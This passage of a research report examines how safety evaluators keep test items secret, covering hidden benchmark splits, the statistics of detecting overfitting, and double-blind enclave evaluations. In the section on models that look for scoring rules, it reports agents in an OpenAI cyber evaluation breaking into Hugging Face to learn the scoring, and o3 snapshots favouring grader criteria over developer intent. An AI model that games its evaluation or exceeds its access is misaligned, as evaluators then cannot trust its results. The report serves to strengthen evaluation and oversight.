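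The foundation separated the two hidden sets because competitions on the first ARC-AGI benchmark used the same 100 hidden tasks for both the running leaderboard and the final ranking. There were four such competitions between 2020 and 2024, only the last of them run by the foundation, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores from those tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for running scores and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that this approach eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set. That is nearly true for the first competition, but each later one that uses the same private tasks reveals a little more about them.

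ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. It tells companies that its evaluations are "Not a Development Tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. On its own, this feedback policy would be too strict for a safety evaluator, because developers need feedback to fix problems. It works for ARC Prize because companies can practice on the public tasks.

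ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unexplained rules, uses an extreme form of the whole-family method. The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden, half semi-private and half private. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the hidden games were designed to use mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones.

An early trial suggests why one or two hidden families are not enough. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The paper gives two games outside the original three as examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on both without a harness. With one of the harnesses, it scored 97.1% on a variant of the first game and still zero on the second. An evaluator with only one hidden game could have concluded, depending on the game, that the harness carried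 over almost perfectly or not at all.

### The private questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts. The two organizations published about 2,500 questions in 2025 and kept a separate set private to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. This division is nearly the reverse of ARC-AGI-3's, because almost all published scores come from the public questions.

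A check like this needs few hidden questions, just enough to detect a large difference between scores on the practice and hidden parts. It is useful to readers only if the exam's makers run it regularly and publish the results. The paper that introduced the exam did not compare scores on the two parts.

### Gaps that people have measured

Published comparisons between public and hidden parts are rare, and most have more than one explanation.

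MLCommons has enough prompts to measure the gap between practice and hidden results. With 12,000 prompts in each half and a violation rate of about 2%, it would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of half a percentage point, if the prompts were independent. However, its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish practice results. The ban stops companies from advertising scores on prompts they have trained on, but it also stops outsiders from comparing the halves. MLCommons could publish the gap instead. It would have to use the online practice test, because the offline one has a different scorer, and a difference between scorers could look like overfitting.

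On the first version of ARC-AGI, models did better on the public evaluation tasks than on the private ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists small samples, contamination, overfitting and uneven difficulty as possible reasons, and says the foundation doesn't know which is right. The public set was older, and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate tasks on about 400 people and arranged the three sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one point. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page says that a system that hasn't overfitted should have scores within a point of each other on all three sets. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public set and an official 72.9% on the semi-private one. Land suggests that new tasks are naturally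 a little harder for a system, and that technical trouble at OpenAI, whose model the system used, lowered the official score. The no-retention mode used to keep the tasks secret also switched off the model's tools, which may have caused part of the gap.

The 3.2-point gap could also be entirely due to luck, since its standard error is about 5.6 points with 120 tasks in each set. ARC Prize now requires the two scores on ARC-AGI-2 to agree within 3 points before it accepts an outside submission. If the tasks behaved like random draws, a system that solved 75% of them, with no unfair advantage on either set, would fail this check about six times in ten. Matching the sets for difficulty lowers the failure rate somewhat, but 3 points still looks too strict for such small sets.

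ARC-AGI-3's designers seem to have misjudged which part of the test was harder. Their March 2026 paper describes the hidden games as much more difficult for both people and AI, but the foundation's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and allows a difference of 15 points. Running a few models on both parts is evidently a better way to compare their difficulty than relying on designers' opinions.

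The choice of harness can matter more than how the test is divided. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. If a developer used one harness for practice and the evaluator used the other for the hidden test, the scores could differ by 37 points without any overfitting.

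### Is a gap of three points real?

In the 1,000-attack example, the model's break rate after the fixes is 2% on the 400 practice attacks and 5% on the 600 hidden ones. If every attack is independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 600) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. The gap of 3 points is about 2.7 times as large, so it would be surprising if the true break rates were equal. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points.

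Now suppose the true gap is exactly 3 points and the evaluator has not yet run the test. The measured gap must exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which gives the evaluator roughly a 75% chance of detecting the problem. With 1,500 attacks, divided in the same proportions, the chance would be about 90%.

An evaluator that wants two retests might use half of the hidden attacks in each. With 300 hidden attacks per retest, the chance of detecting the same gap falls to about 55%. Comparisons within the hidden set are weaker too. The 3% and 6% in the earlier table differ by 3 points with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference is only weak evidence that unfamiliar families cause more trouble.

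Related attacks make all these figures too optimistic. If one attack in a family works, the others probably do too, so ten related attacks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. The table assumes families of ten, with each family entirely in either the practice part or the hidden part.

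| Correlation within a family | Effective number of attacks, practice and hidden | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 and 600 | 1.1 points | 75% |
| 0.2 | 143 and 214 | 1.9 points | 35% |
| 0.5 | 73 and 109 | 2.7 points | 20% |

The chance would be about 58% with a correlation of 0.5 and 500 families of two attacks instead of 100 families of ten. An evaluator with money for 1,000 attacks should therefore add more kinds of attack before adding more variants. It should also report the number of families, since two tests of 1,000 attacks can provide very different amounts of evidence.

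Even a statistically significant gap between the practice and hidden results may not come from overfitting. An evaluator will be tempted to hide its cleverest attacks, because those are the ones it least wants to lose. Suppose that 10% of the practice attacks and 25% of the hidden ones succeeded before the fixes, and 2% and 5% succeeded afterwards. Both rates fell by four-fifths, so the fixes carried over fully to the hidden attacks, and a gap remains only because those attacks were harder to defend against. If both rates had started at 10%, the same final rates would mean that the fixes stopped four-fifths of the successful practice attacks but only half of the hidden ones, which would suggest overfitting.

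Random assignment prevents this kind of bias. The two parts will still differ a little by chance, but the standard error accounts for that. If the evaluator hides whole families, it should choose them at random. The baseline run in step 4 also protects against this bias, and it is the only protection available if the evaluator has already divided the test in some other way.

A small gap between practice and hidden scores may mean that the developer made a general repair, or that the hidden attacks leaked. ARC Prize watches for leaks by tracking the difference between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have become known. An evaluator can check which explanation is right by testing the model on newly written attacks.

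### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced the small-overlap crash test. A car drives at 40 miles an hour and hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. At first the institute tested only the driver's side. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and ratings improved.

In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had earned the top rating, "good", for protecting the driver, but only one would have earned it on the passenger's side. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". The institute started rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were "good".

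The passenger's side worked like a hidden family of attacks, because the danger was the same but the manufacturers had no test to design for. The results don't prove that anyone was cynical, since every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger, so it made sense to strengthen the driver's side first. Most of the seven also gave the passenger at least acceptable protection, which suggests that much of the engineering carried over. But buyers who saw a "good" rating could easily have assumed it covered the whole front of the car.

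Unlike a developer facing a hidden set, car manufacturers knew which side the institute would leave untested. If the institute had announced that it would choose the side to test at random for each model, manufacturers would have had a reason to strengthen both sides from the start, even with only one crash per model.

### Private content and public design

Economists have studied this kind of randomness. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led preprint (Truong, Wang and colleagues), reviews models in which one party sets a test and another decides how much effort to put into passing it. In one model, the test-setter announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, so the other party has to spread its effort instead of concentrating on whatever counts most. Under certain conditions, this works better than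 the best fully transparent test.

Truong and colleagues argue that an evaluator should keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose publisher keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

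This is a sensible division, though the preprint's evidence for it is limited. It relies on theory and five case studies, and doesn't measure the gap in scores between public and private versions of any test. Its closest evidence is a second-hand example in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older Codeforces programming problems and none of ten recent ones. Luck would almost never produce that result, but the newer problems may have been harder, so memorisation isn't the only possible explanation.

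Some of the theory that Truong and colleagues review also gives reasons against hiding tests. Secrecy can make a test less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what the party being tested believes about it, and several developers could pool their results to work out what a fixed hidden test contains.

The preprint is least convincing on scoring. It classes scoring rules as content that should stay private, but elsewhere lists scoring criteria among the things evaluators should publish. AILuminate has a better compromise for a safety test. MLCommons, which runs it, publishes its standard for an unacceptable answer so that developers know what to fix, and hides only the models that apply that standard.

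### What a hidden set costs

Evaluators pay to write a hidden set and pay again each time they replace it. Running it can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private ARC games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, above the $10,000 limit in the foundation's current policy. Checking the games on people was cheaper. At about $13 per attempt, ten players for each of the 135 games would cost around $17,000 before bonuses, not counting the rejected games or the designers' time. Safety evaluators can't use people to calibrate attacks in this way, but they can run a few older models on both the practice and hidden parts.

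Because good items are expensive, hidden sets tend to be small, which makes their scores noisy. Hidden sets can also contain errors that nobody outside will find. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that researchers searched thousands of test items and found that as many as one in twenty were invalid. If one in twenty of the 600 hidden attacks in the example were faulty, that would be 30 attacks, the same number that appeared to succeed, so in the worst case the whole 5% success rate could be a scoring error.

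Outsiders can find such errors when the questions are public. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the public chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Outsiders could not have checked the exam's private questions in this way.

Outsiders also can't reproduce a score on a hidden set. *Schema* (2026), a study of a new kind of AI agent, used only the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found that an agent could win all 25 public games by unintelligent means, such as repeating a single action, but couldn't check whether the 55 private games could be won the same way. According to ARC Prize, one of the foundation's 2026 prizewinners reported that checks on the public games did not reliably predict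 a program's place on the leaderboard.

An evaluator can reduce these drawbacks without giving the developer the hidden set. It can have a second evaluator check and repeat the test in confidence. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods, though not each result. The evaluator can also publish retired attacks that wouldn't help criminals, along with models' scores on them. Outsiders would find errors late, but could then correct the old results and judge how far to trust the evaluator's next hidden set.

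## How to keep test items secret while testing a company's model

A hidden test set is only useful while it stays hidden, and testing a model can expose it. A company's model normally runs on the company's own servers, so an evaluator that tests it there has to send the company every secret item.

### The path of one item through a test

Suppose one of the 400 attacks in the earlier example is a role-play in three messages that tries to get the model's help with malware. In an ordinary test it passes through roughly these stages:

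1. The evaluator's harness sends the first message over an encrypted connection. This keeps out eavesdroppers, but the developer's servers decrypt the message on arrival because the model needs readable text.
2. A gateway checks the account and its usage limits. It usually logs the request, and the log may include the text.
3. Safety filters read the message. If it looks harmful, they may save it for a human reviewer.
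4. The model processes the message and answers. The servers may keep the text in a cache for a while to save work on the next message.
5. If the model can search the web, it may put part of the item into a query, which then reaches a search engine and perhaps other sites.
6. The servers send back the answer, and have now handled the full transcript.
7. If the evaluator uses an AI model as a judge, it sends the item, the answer and the scoring rule to whichever company runs the judge.
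8. Later, stored logs may reach an engineer who is studying failures, or a team that collects training data.

An evaluator that plans to disclose only a total score has therefore already sent the developer all 400 attacks. Safeguard tests are especially exposed at the third stage, because the filters are built to detect and save messages like these. The developer could also easily find the items in its logs, since few outsiders have accounts on an unreleased model.

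It is harder to say how often such leaks happen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) argues that contracts and no-logging rules may not prevent accidental leaks. It cites research that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, but the tests in that research were public mathematics benchmarks. The paper gives no example of a developer training on an evaluator's private prompts, which is only mildly reassuring because an outsider would rarely notice such training.

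### Promises, retention settings and markers

An evaluator can protect its items in five main ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it proves | Whom the evaluator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A contractual promise | The developer agreed to a rule | Everyone at the developer who can reach the items |
| Zero data retention | The developer has a policy of deleting requests | The developer, to have built and configured the system correctly |
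| Marker strings | A leak, if the marker turns up later; nothing if it doesn't | The developer, until a leak comes to light |
| Running the model on the evaluator's machines | The items never reached the developer's servers | The evaluator's own staff, and the developer to have supplied the right model |
| Secure hardware | Approved software handled the items in encrypted memory | The chip makers, the cloud company, whoever checked the software, and the developer to have supplied the right model |

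A contract gives the evaluator a remedy if it discovers a breach, but no means of discovering one.

Under zero data retention, the developer's servers process each request and then delete it. If this works, it prevents most of the logging and later reuse listed above. But Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, writes that companies offer it as a policy and give customers no evidence that their software enforces it. According to Kang, in November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, and some of the failures affected requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such companies, then removed 125 connections from its list of those eligible for zero retention. Kang mentions no failures involving an evaluator's test, but evaluators rely on the same kind of promise.

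Before relying on a company's no-data-retention setting, an evaluator should ask whether it also covers flagged messages, crash reports and cached text. The setting can also change what the evaluator measures, as it did in a test on ARC-AGI-2, where it switched off a model's tools.

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of text that an evaluator puts in its test files so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. If a model later reproduces a long random marker, it has almost certainly seen the file or a copy. Failure to reproduce the marker proves very little, because someone may have deleted it and kept the items, or the model may have learned the items without memorising the marker.

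An obvious marker also shouldn't go in the prompt, because it would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The evaluator could instead use a natural detail, such as an invoice number drawn at random for each scenario. After retiring the item, the evaluator could check whether a newer model assigns that number a higher probability than 999 other random numbers. A model that had never seen the item would rank the real number first about one time in 1,000. If each developer received a different number, the evaluator could also tell whose copy had leaked. This check would detect a leak only after a model had trained on the item.

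### Running the model on the evaluator's machines

When a developer publishes its model's weights, the evaluator can download them and run the test on a computer with no outside connection. This protection is simple and very strong, and the evaluator has little reason to use anything else for such models.

Developers of proprietary models have good reasons not to hand over their weights, which are expensive to produce and would let a thief run the model without safeguards. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for particular kinds of study, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading proprietary model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

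Even if a developer agreed to hand over its model's weights, many safeguard evaluations would also require its filters, monitors and account-ban systems. These are separate from the weights, and AISI's work on biological misuse was largely about getting past them.

The evaluator also needs to know that it received the right model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer could swap versions between a test and a release to look better in each. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised an official emissions test from details such as steering wheel position and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer usually knows when someone is testing its model, so it wouldn't need to detect the test. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, because a developer can submit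 an unusually cautious model without knowing any of the questions. A version number that the developer can't quietly reuse for a different model would help, and it need not reveal anything about how the model works.

### How a secure enclave hides secrets from both sides

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

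The evaluator also needs to know what software is running inside the enclave, since a program there could send the test items to the developer. The chip therefore produces a signed report, called an attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The evaluator sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The evaluator then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and uploads its items only if they match.

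A matching fingerprint is most useful when anyone can build the program from its public source code and get exactly the same file. Otherwise the evaluator knows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

These guarantees protect one user from a dishonest cloud company. A double-blind evaluation, in which the developer can't see the items and the evaluator can't see the model's weights, has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues explain this with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each enter their own balance. The program outputs who is richer and then deletes everything.

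An AI test is harder because the developer doesn't want to show all the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can accept code it can't read without that code leaking the test items.

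### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind tried this with four partners. One was the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator. MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software used to coordinate the test. The fourth partner, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage that works on independent auditing.

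The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test and prepare the model, the items and the code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks for the signed report and checks the software.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy items to practise with.
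5. Each side uploads its real material and code, with secret parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

AVERI tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on AILuminate prompts from a reserve that no model had processed before. These prompts covered hazards including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

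In the general design, only summary figures leave the enclave. AVERI's run released more, because its staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter that summarises AVERI's report on the pilot, describes a confidential report that Google received afterwards, with qualitative findings and a few figures. An evaluator has to write such a report carefully, because one vivid example of a failure can reveal the prompt that produced it.

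The partners published no safety score for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can run a test this way, but the public cannot tell from it whether the model passed. The pilot was an advance on the trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. According to MINT Research, moving the material into the enclave and running the test took just over a minute.

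Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at under 5%, but they took this figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements and did not measure it in the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were the main burden, though they don't give the total time people spent on them. An evaluator with a week before launch could easily spend all of it on this work, so the two sides would need to settle the paperwork and approve most of the code before the model was ready. According to Brundage, AVERI took no payment for the work, though it does accept free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

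AVERI could not inspect some proprietary code in the enclave or check it against the approved list. Google would have needed to rebuild too much of its software to run Gemini entirely on open-source components, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

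The most serious limit is that AVERI relied on Google for part of the proof that its prompts were hidden from Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The technical report supports the claim that Google probably could not have seen the test prompts without deliberately subverting its own system. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), makes the stronger claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The system still protects prompts much better than an ordinary test, where they arrive in readable form and can end up in a log by accident. A government worried about deliberate spying would want to run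 the enclave at another cloud company and verify the report independently.

It would also want outsiders to attack the system first. The technical report describes no independent attempt to break the set-up, and all thirty of its authors belong to organisations that took part, half of them to Google. WhatsApp hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit a different enclave system, which runs AI on private messages. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to add harmful code without changing the fingerprint. The audit led to fixes, but the flaw shows that an attestation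 covers only what the system measured.

The pilot was also small, using one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold its weights, and Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected machines. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been on sale for a year. Nobody has reported using this method on a leading model before its release, when secrecy matters most.

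### When each side needs what the other hides

Bucknall and colleagues describe the underlying conflict with sets. Call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. Each has a private set, P_M or P_E, of information that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, of information that it needs from the other for the test. There is a privacy problem if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅,

which means that the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide. There is also one if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, where the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide. If both are true, the problem is mutual.

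"Information" here includes access to a model and assurances about how the other side behaves. A developer may keep private the weights, the training data, the design of its safeguards and the exact version under test. An evaluator may need several of these. It may want a version without safeguards to measure the model's full ability, or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which make results less noisy. Developers hesitate to share those probabilities because they can also help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

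The evaluator's private set contains its test items, methods and scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may not need to see any of these. The developer does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting any secrets it has received. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the evaluator does, but doing so would reveal the test items.

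The conflict over test items is partly avoidable. A trusted third party could watch the test and tell the developer only whether the evaluator kept to the rules. This needs no special hardware, but both sides have to find someone they trust, and the developer has to give up some control. The conflict over the model's secrets is harder to avoid. An evaluator can use an enclave to test weights it can't see, but still won't learn what was in the training data.

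Developers can object that an evaluator who hides its methods will do worse work. Anthropic made this point in 2023 about an early audit by the team that became METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator may waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but its result will be more independent. That seems a good trade for the test items, but less clearly so for the harness, where a developer's advice can make a large difference to the score.

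### Long tasks, human attackers and transcripts

The pilot sent prompts to a model and collected answers. Many of the most important safety tests are more complicated.

In a cyber test, the model may work for hours with a command line, a browser and a simulated company network. All of these have to run inside the protected area, or the test items will leak out through them. Each tool also adds code that both sides must inspect, and useful tools often need to send data to other programs, which the approved list forbids. The practical solution is probably to seal a group of machines together and let data move freely among them. Web search would remain a problem, because the search engine has to read the model's queries, and those could reveal test items.

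Human attackers could in principle type their messages into an enclave and read the replies. The developer then could not see what they were doing with a model whose safeguards might have been removed. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may want assurance during the test, as well as afterwards, that outside attackers are staying within their legal permission. One compromise would be an encrypted record that a third party could open in a dispute. The attackers would also lose the frequent conversations with engineers that made the 2025 repairs so quick, so secrecy suits a final check better than a search for faults.

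Reviewing transcripts also sets the developer's need for secrecy against the evaluator's. A total score doesn't show whether a model cheated, misunderstood a task or recognised the test, so someone has to read the transcripts, preferably including the model's raw reasoning. Developers guard that reasoning because competitors could learn from large amounts of it. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research has proposed letting evaluators read it on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how much data can leave. This protects the developer well, but the transcripts contain the evaluator's test items, which would then be on the developer's machines. An enclave could instead let evaluators study the full transcripts and take away only their notes. AVERI's staff had an easier task because they were grading short answers and could decrypt them all.

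### Models that look for the scoring rules

The tested model may also try to learn about the test. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

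The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI investigated itself. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found increasingly complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the model, and concluded that training had then reinforced the behaviour.

Apollo Research studied snapshots of o3 from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. It first trained the snapshots further on invented documents, then tested what they did when the grader's criteria conflicted with the developer's wishes. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late snapshot followed the grader's criteria 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The experiment was unusual and these figures come from a single scenario, but they fit the idea that models trained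 hard on graded tasks start trying to satisfy the grader.

An evaluator therefore has to hide the scoring rule from the model as well as from the company. It can keep the grading program on a machine the model can't reach and score the transcripts after the run ends. AVERI's approach had this advantage because its staff did the grading outside the enclave. The more general design, which lets an evaluator put its grading code in the same enclave as the model, needs a barrier between the code and the model. Stating clearly in the task what counts as success may also help, since it gives an agent less reason to look for the scoring rule.

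Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. This could work for some kinds of tampering if the system keeps measuring the software during the run. But they describe taking fingerprints as the software loads, so the system might miss later changes. The check also wouldn't catch a model that only reads the scoring rule, because reading it doesn't change the software.

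### A secret test can still be a bad test

Keeping test items secret prevents developers from tuning a model to them, but it doesn't make the items resemble what real attackers do. If an evaluator's 400 secret attacks are all blunt requests in English, a model that refuses every one without having been tuned to them may still help someone who asks in Malay or spreads the request over ten messages.

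Keeping AILuminate's prompts secret would not remove the benchmark's other limits, which MLCommons acknowledges. It warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, and that the benchmark leaves out several important hazards. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, rather than collecting them from real users. Results can also differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour, partly because any set of prompts is a small sample of the endless possible ones.

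The Singapore institute's part of the pilot addressed one of these gaps with prompts about harms specific to Singapore, which a general benchmark could easily miss. Because the reserve prompts in AVERI's part had been kept secret, no model had ever processed them, so there were no earlier results to show how hard they were or which ones were faulty.

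## How to choose the terms of access and report them

A developer could see all of an outside safety test, see only its result, or practise on one part and then be tested on the rest. There are good arguments for each policy, and the best choice depends on what the test is for.

### Three positions and their best arguments

A developer that sees the whole test can reproduce every failure, find broken scoring rules and dispute results it thinks are unfair. The right to dispute a result matters most when a bad score can delay a launch, since few people would accept a penalty without seeing the evidence for it. The 2026 recommendations for independent verification organisations come closest to supporting such full access, as they would give the assessed company the full record.

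Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evidence about risk should be public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on experts' private judgement of whether a company is safe. Publishing evidence is different from giving developers the test items, but an evaluator that publishes everything does both.

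After full disclosure, the evaluator needs a new test to find out whether the developer's repairs work beyond the disclosed cases. Developers also may not correct many of the test's errors, as the slow correction of FrontierMath suggests.

The best argument for showing only the result is that real attackers won't send the developer their plans in advance. Secrecy also spares the evaluator from writing new items after every round and from arguing about whether a filter rule counts as training. Few people seem to defend this policy in its pure form, but a classified American test of cyber skills, set in motion by a June 2026 executive order, may come close to it in practice. The order asks developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier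 AI Safety* (2026). The government has security reasons to classify such a test, so the secrecy doesn't show that it opposes giving developers feedback.

The Federation of American Scientists article criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the work. Their review would address the criticism without showing developers the test, but a developer told only that 10% of attacks succeeded still wouldn't know what to fix.

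Sharing in stages is a compromise in which the developer gets a practice set first and the evaluator retests the model on hidden items before release. MLCommons and ARC Prize already divide their benchmarks in roughly this way, though neither decides whether a model may be released. The main objections are that the evaluator has to write more items and find time for two tests, and that a small hidden set may miss a real problem.

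Staged access is the best default when a developer has faults to repair and the evaluator can supply enough test items. The experiments on training models to behave better also support it, because a few varied failures with good explanations often improved a model's behaviour more than many similar ones. Some tests need more or less secrecy than staged access provides.

### Five questions to settle before the test

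1. What claim does the score have to support? A claim that the developer fixed one known flaw needs no secrecy at all, but a claim about unfamiliar attacks does.
2. How much does the developer need to see to make the repair? The evaluator should start with a written description and add transcripts only if an engineer couldn't reproduce the fault without them.
3. Can the evaluator write and check new items before the retest? If it can, disclosing the old ones costs little.
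4. Could the items themselves help someone cause harm? If so, the evaluator should limit who sees them, even if everyone involved is honest.
5. Does the result decide a release or feed a public ranking? A release decision may justify a round of repairs first. For a ranking, the evaluator can simply test the version on sale, on the same terms for everyone.

The claim comes first because it determines what the other answers have to protect.

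| Claim | What the developer may see beforehand | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The developer fixed this flaw" | The whole attack | Run the same attack again |
| "The safeguards stop new attacks of familiar kinds" | Other attacks from the same families | Hidden attacks from those families |
| "The safeguards stop unfamiliar kinds of attack" | Attacks from other families | Hidden families |
| "A skilled team could not break in within 60 hours" | All the old attacks | A team that invents new ones |
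| "This model is safer than that one" | The same material for both developers | The same hidden items for both models |

The answers can conflict when the developer needs transcripts for an urgent repair and the evaluator has no time to write replacement tests. The evaluator should then hand over the transcripts and make a weaker claim. It can report that it found a fault and that the developer says the fault is fixed, but it can't report a new break rate.

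### A biological capability test

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 difficult questions about making and handling dangerous viruses. The score has to support the claim that the model would give a would-be attacker little expert help.

A high score usually means that the model has learned some biology, not that it has a fault to repair. The developer needs only the total score and the general topic to strengthen its safeguards, restrict who may use the model or remove certain subjects from the training data. A breakdown by topic would add little, because the standard error is about 11 percentage points when a model gets half of 20 questions on a topic right.

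Evaluators also have strong reasons to hide the items. A question can reveal which step in a process is difficult, and its answer may explain how to get past that step. Replacing exposed items is slow because specialists have to write and check the new ones. A developer with the questions could also train its model to fail those 100 while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact.

The evaluator should therefore discuss its method with the developer but keep the questions and transcripts to itself. The discussion matters because a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to bring out the model's full abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task they represent. The paper calls for developers to state such assumptions and have outside experts review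 the justification. A second evaluator with the right clearance could check the questions and answers at the same time.

The developer can fairly complain that it has to trust a test it can't read. If the model's answers are alarming enough to need explaining, the evaluator could show a few transcripts in person to a small number of the developer's biosecurity staff. The evaluator should then replace the questions that appeared in those transcripts.

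### A safeguard test

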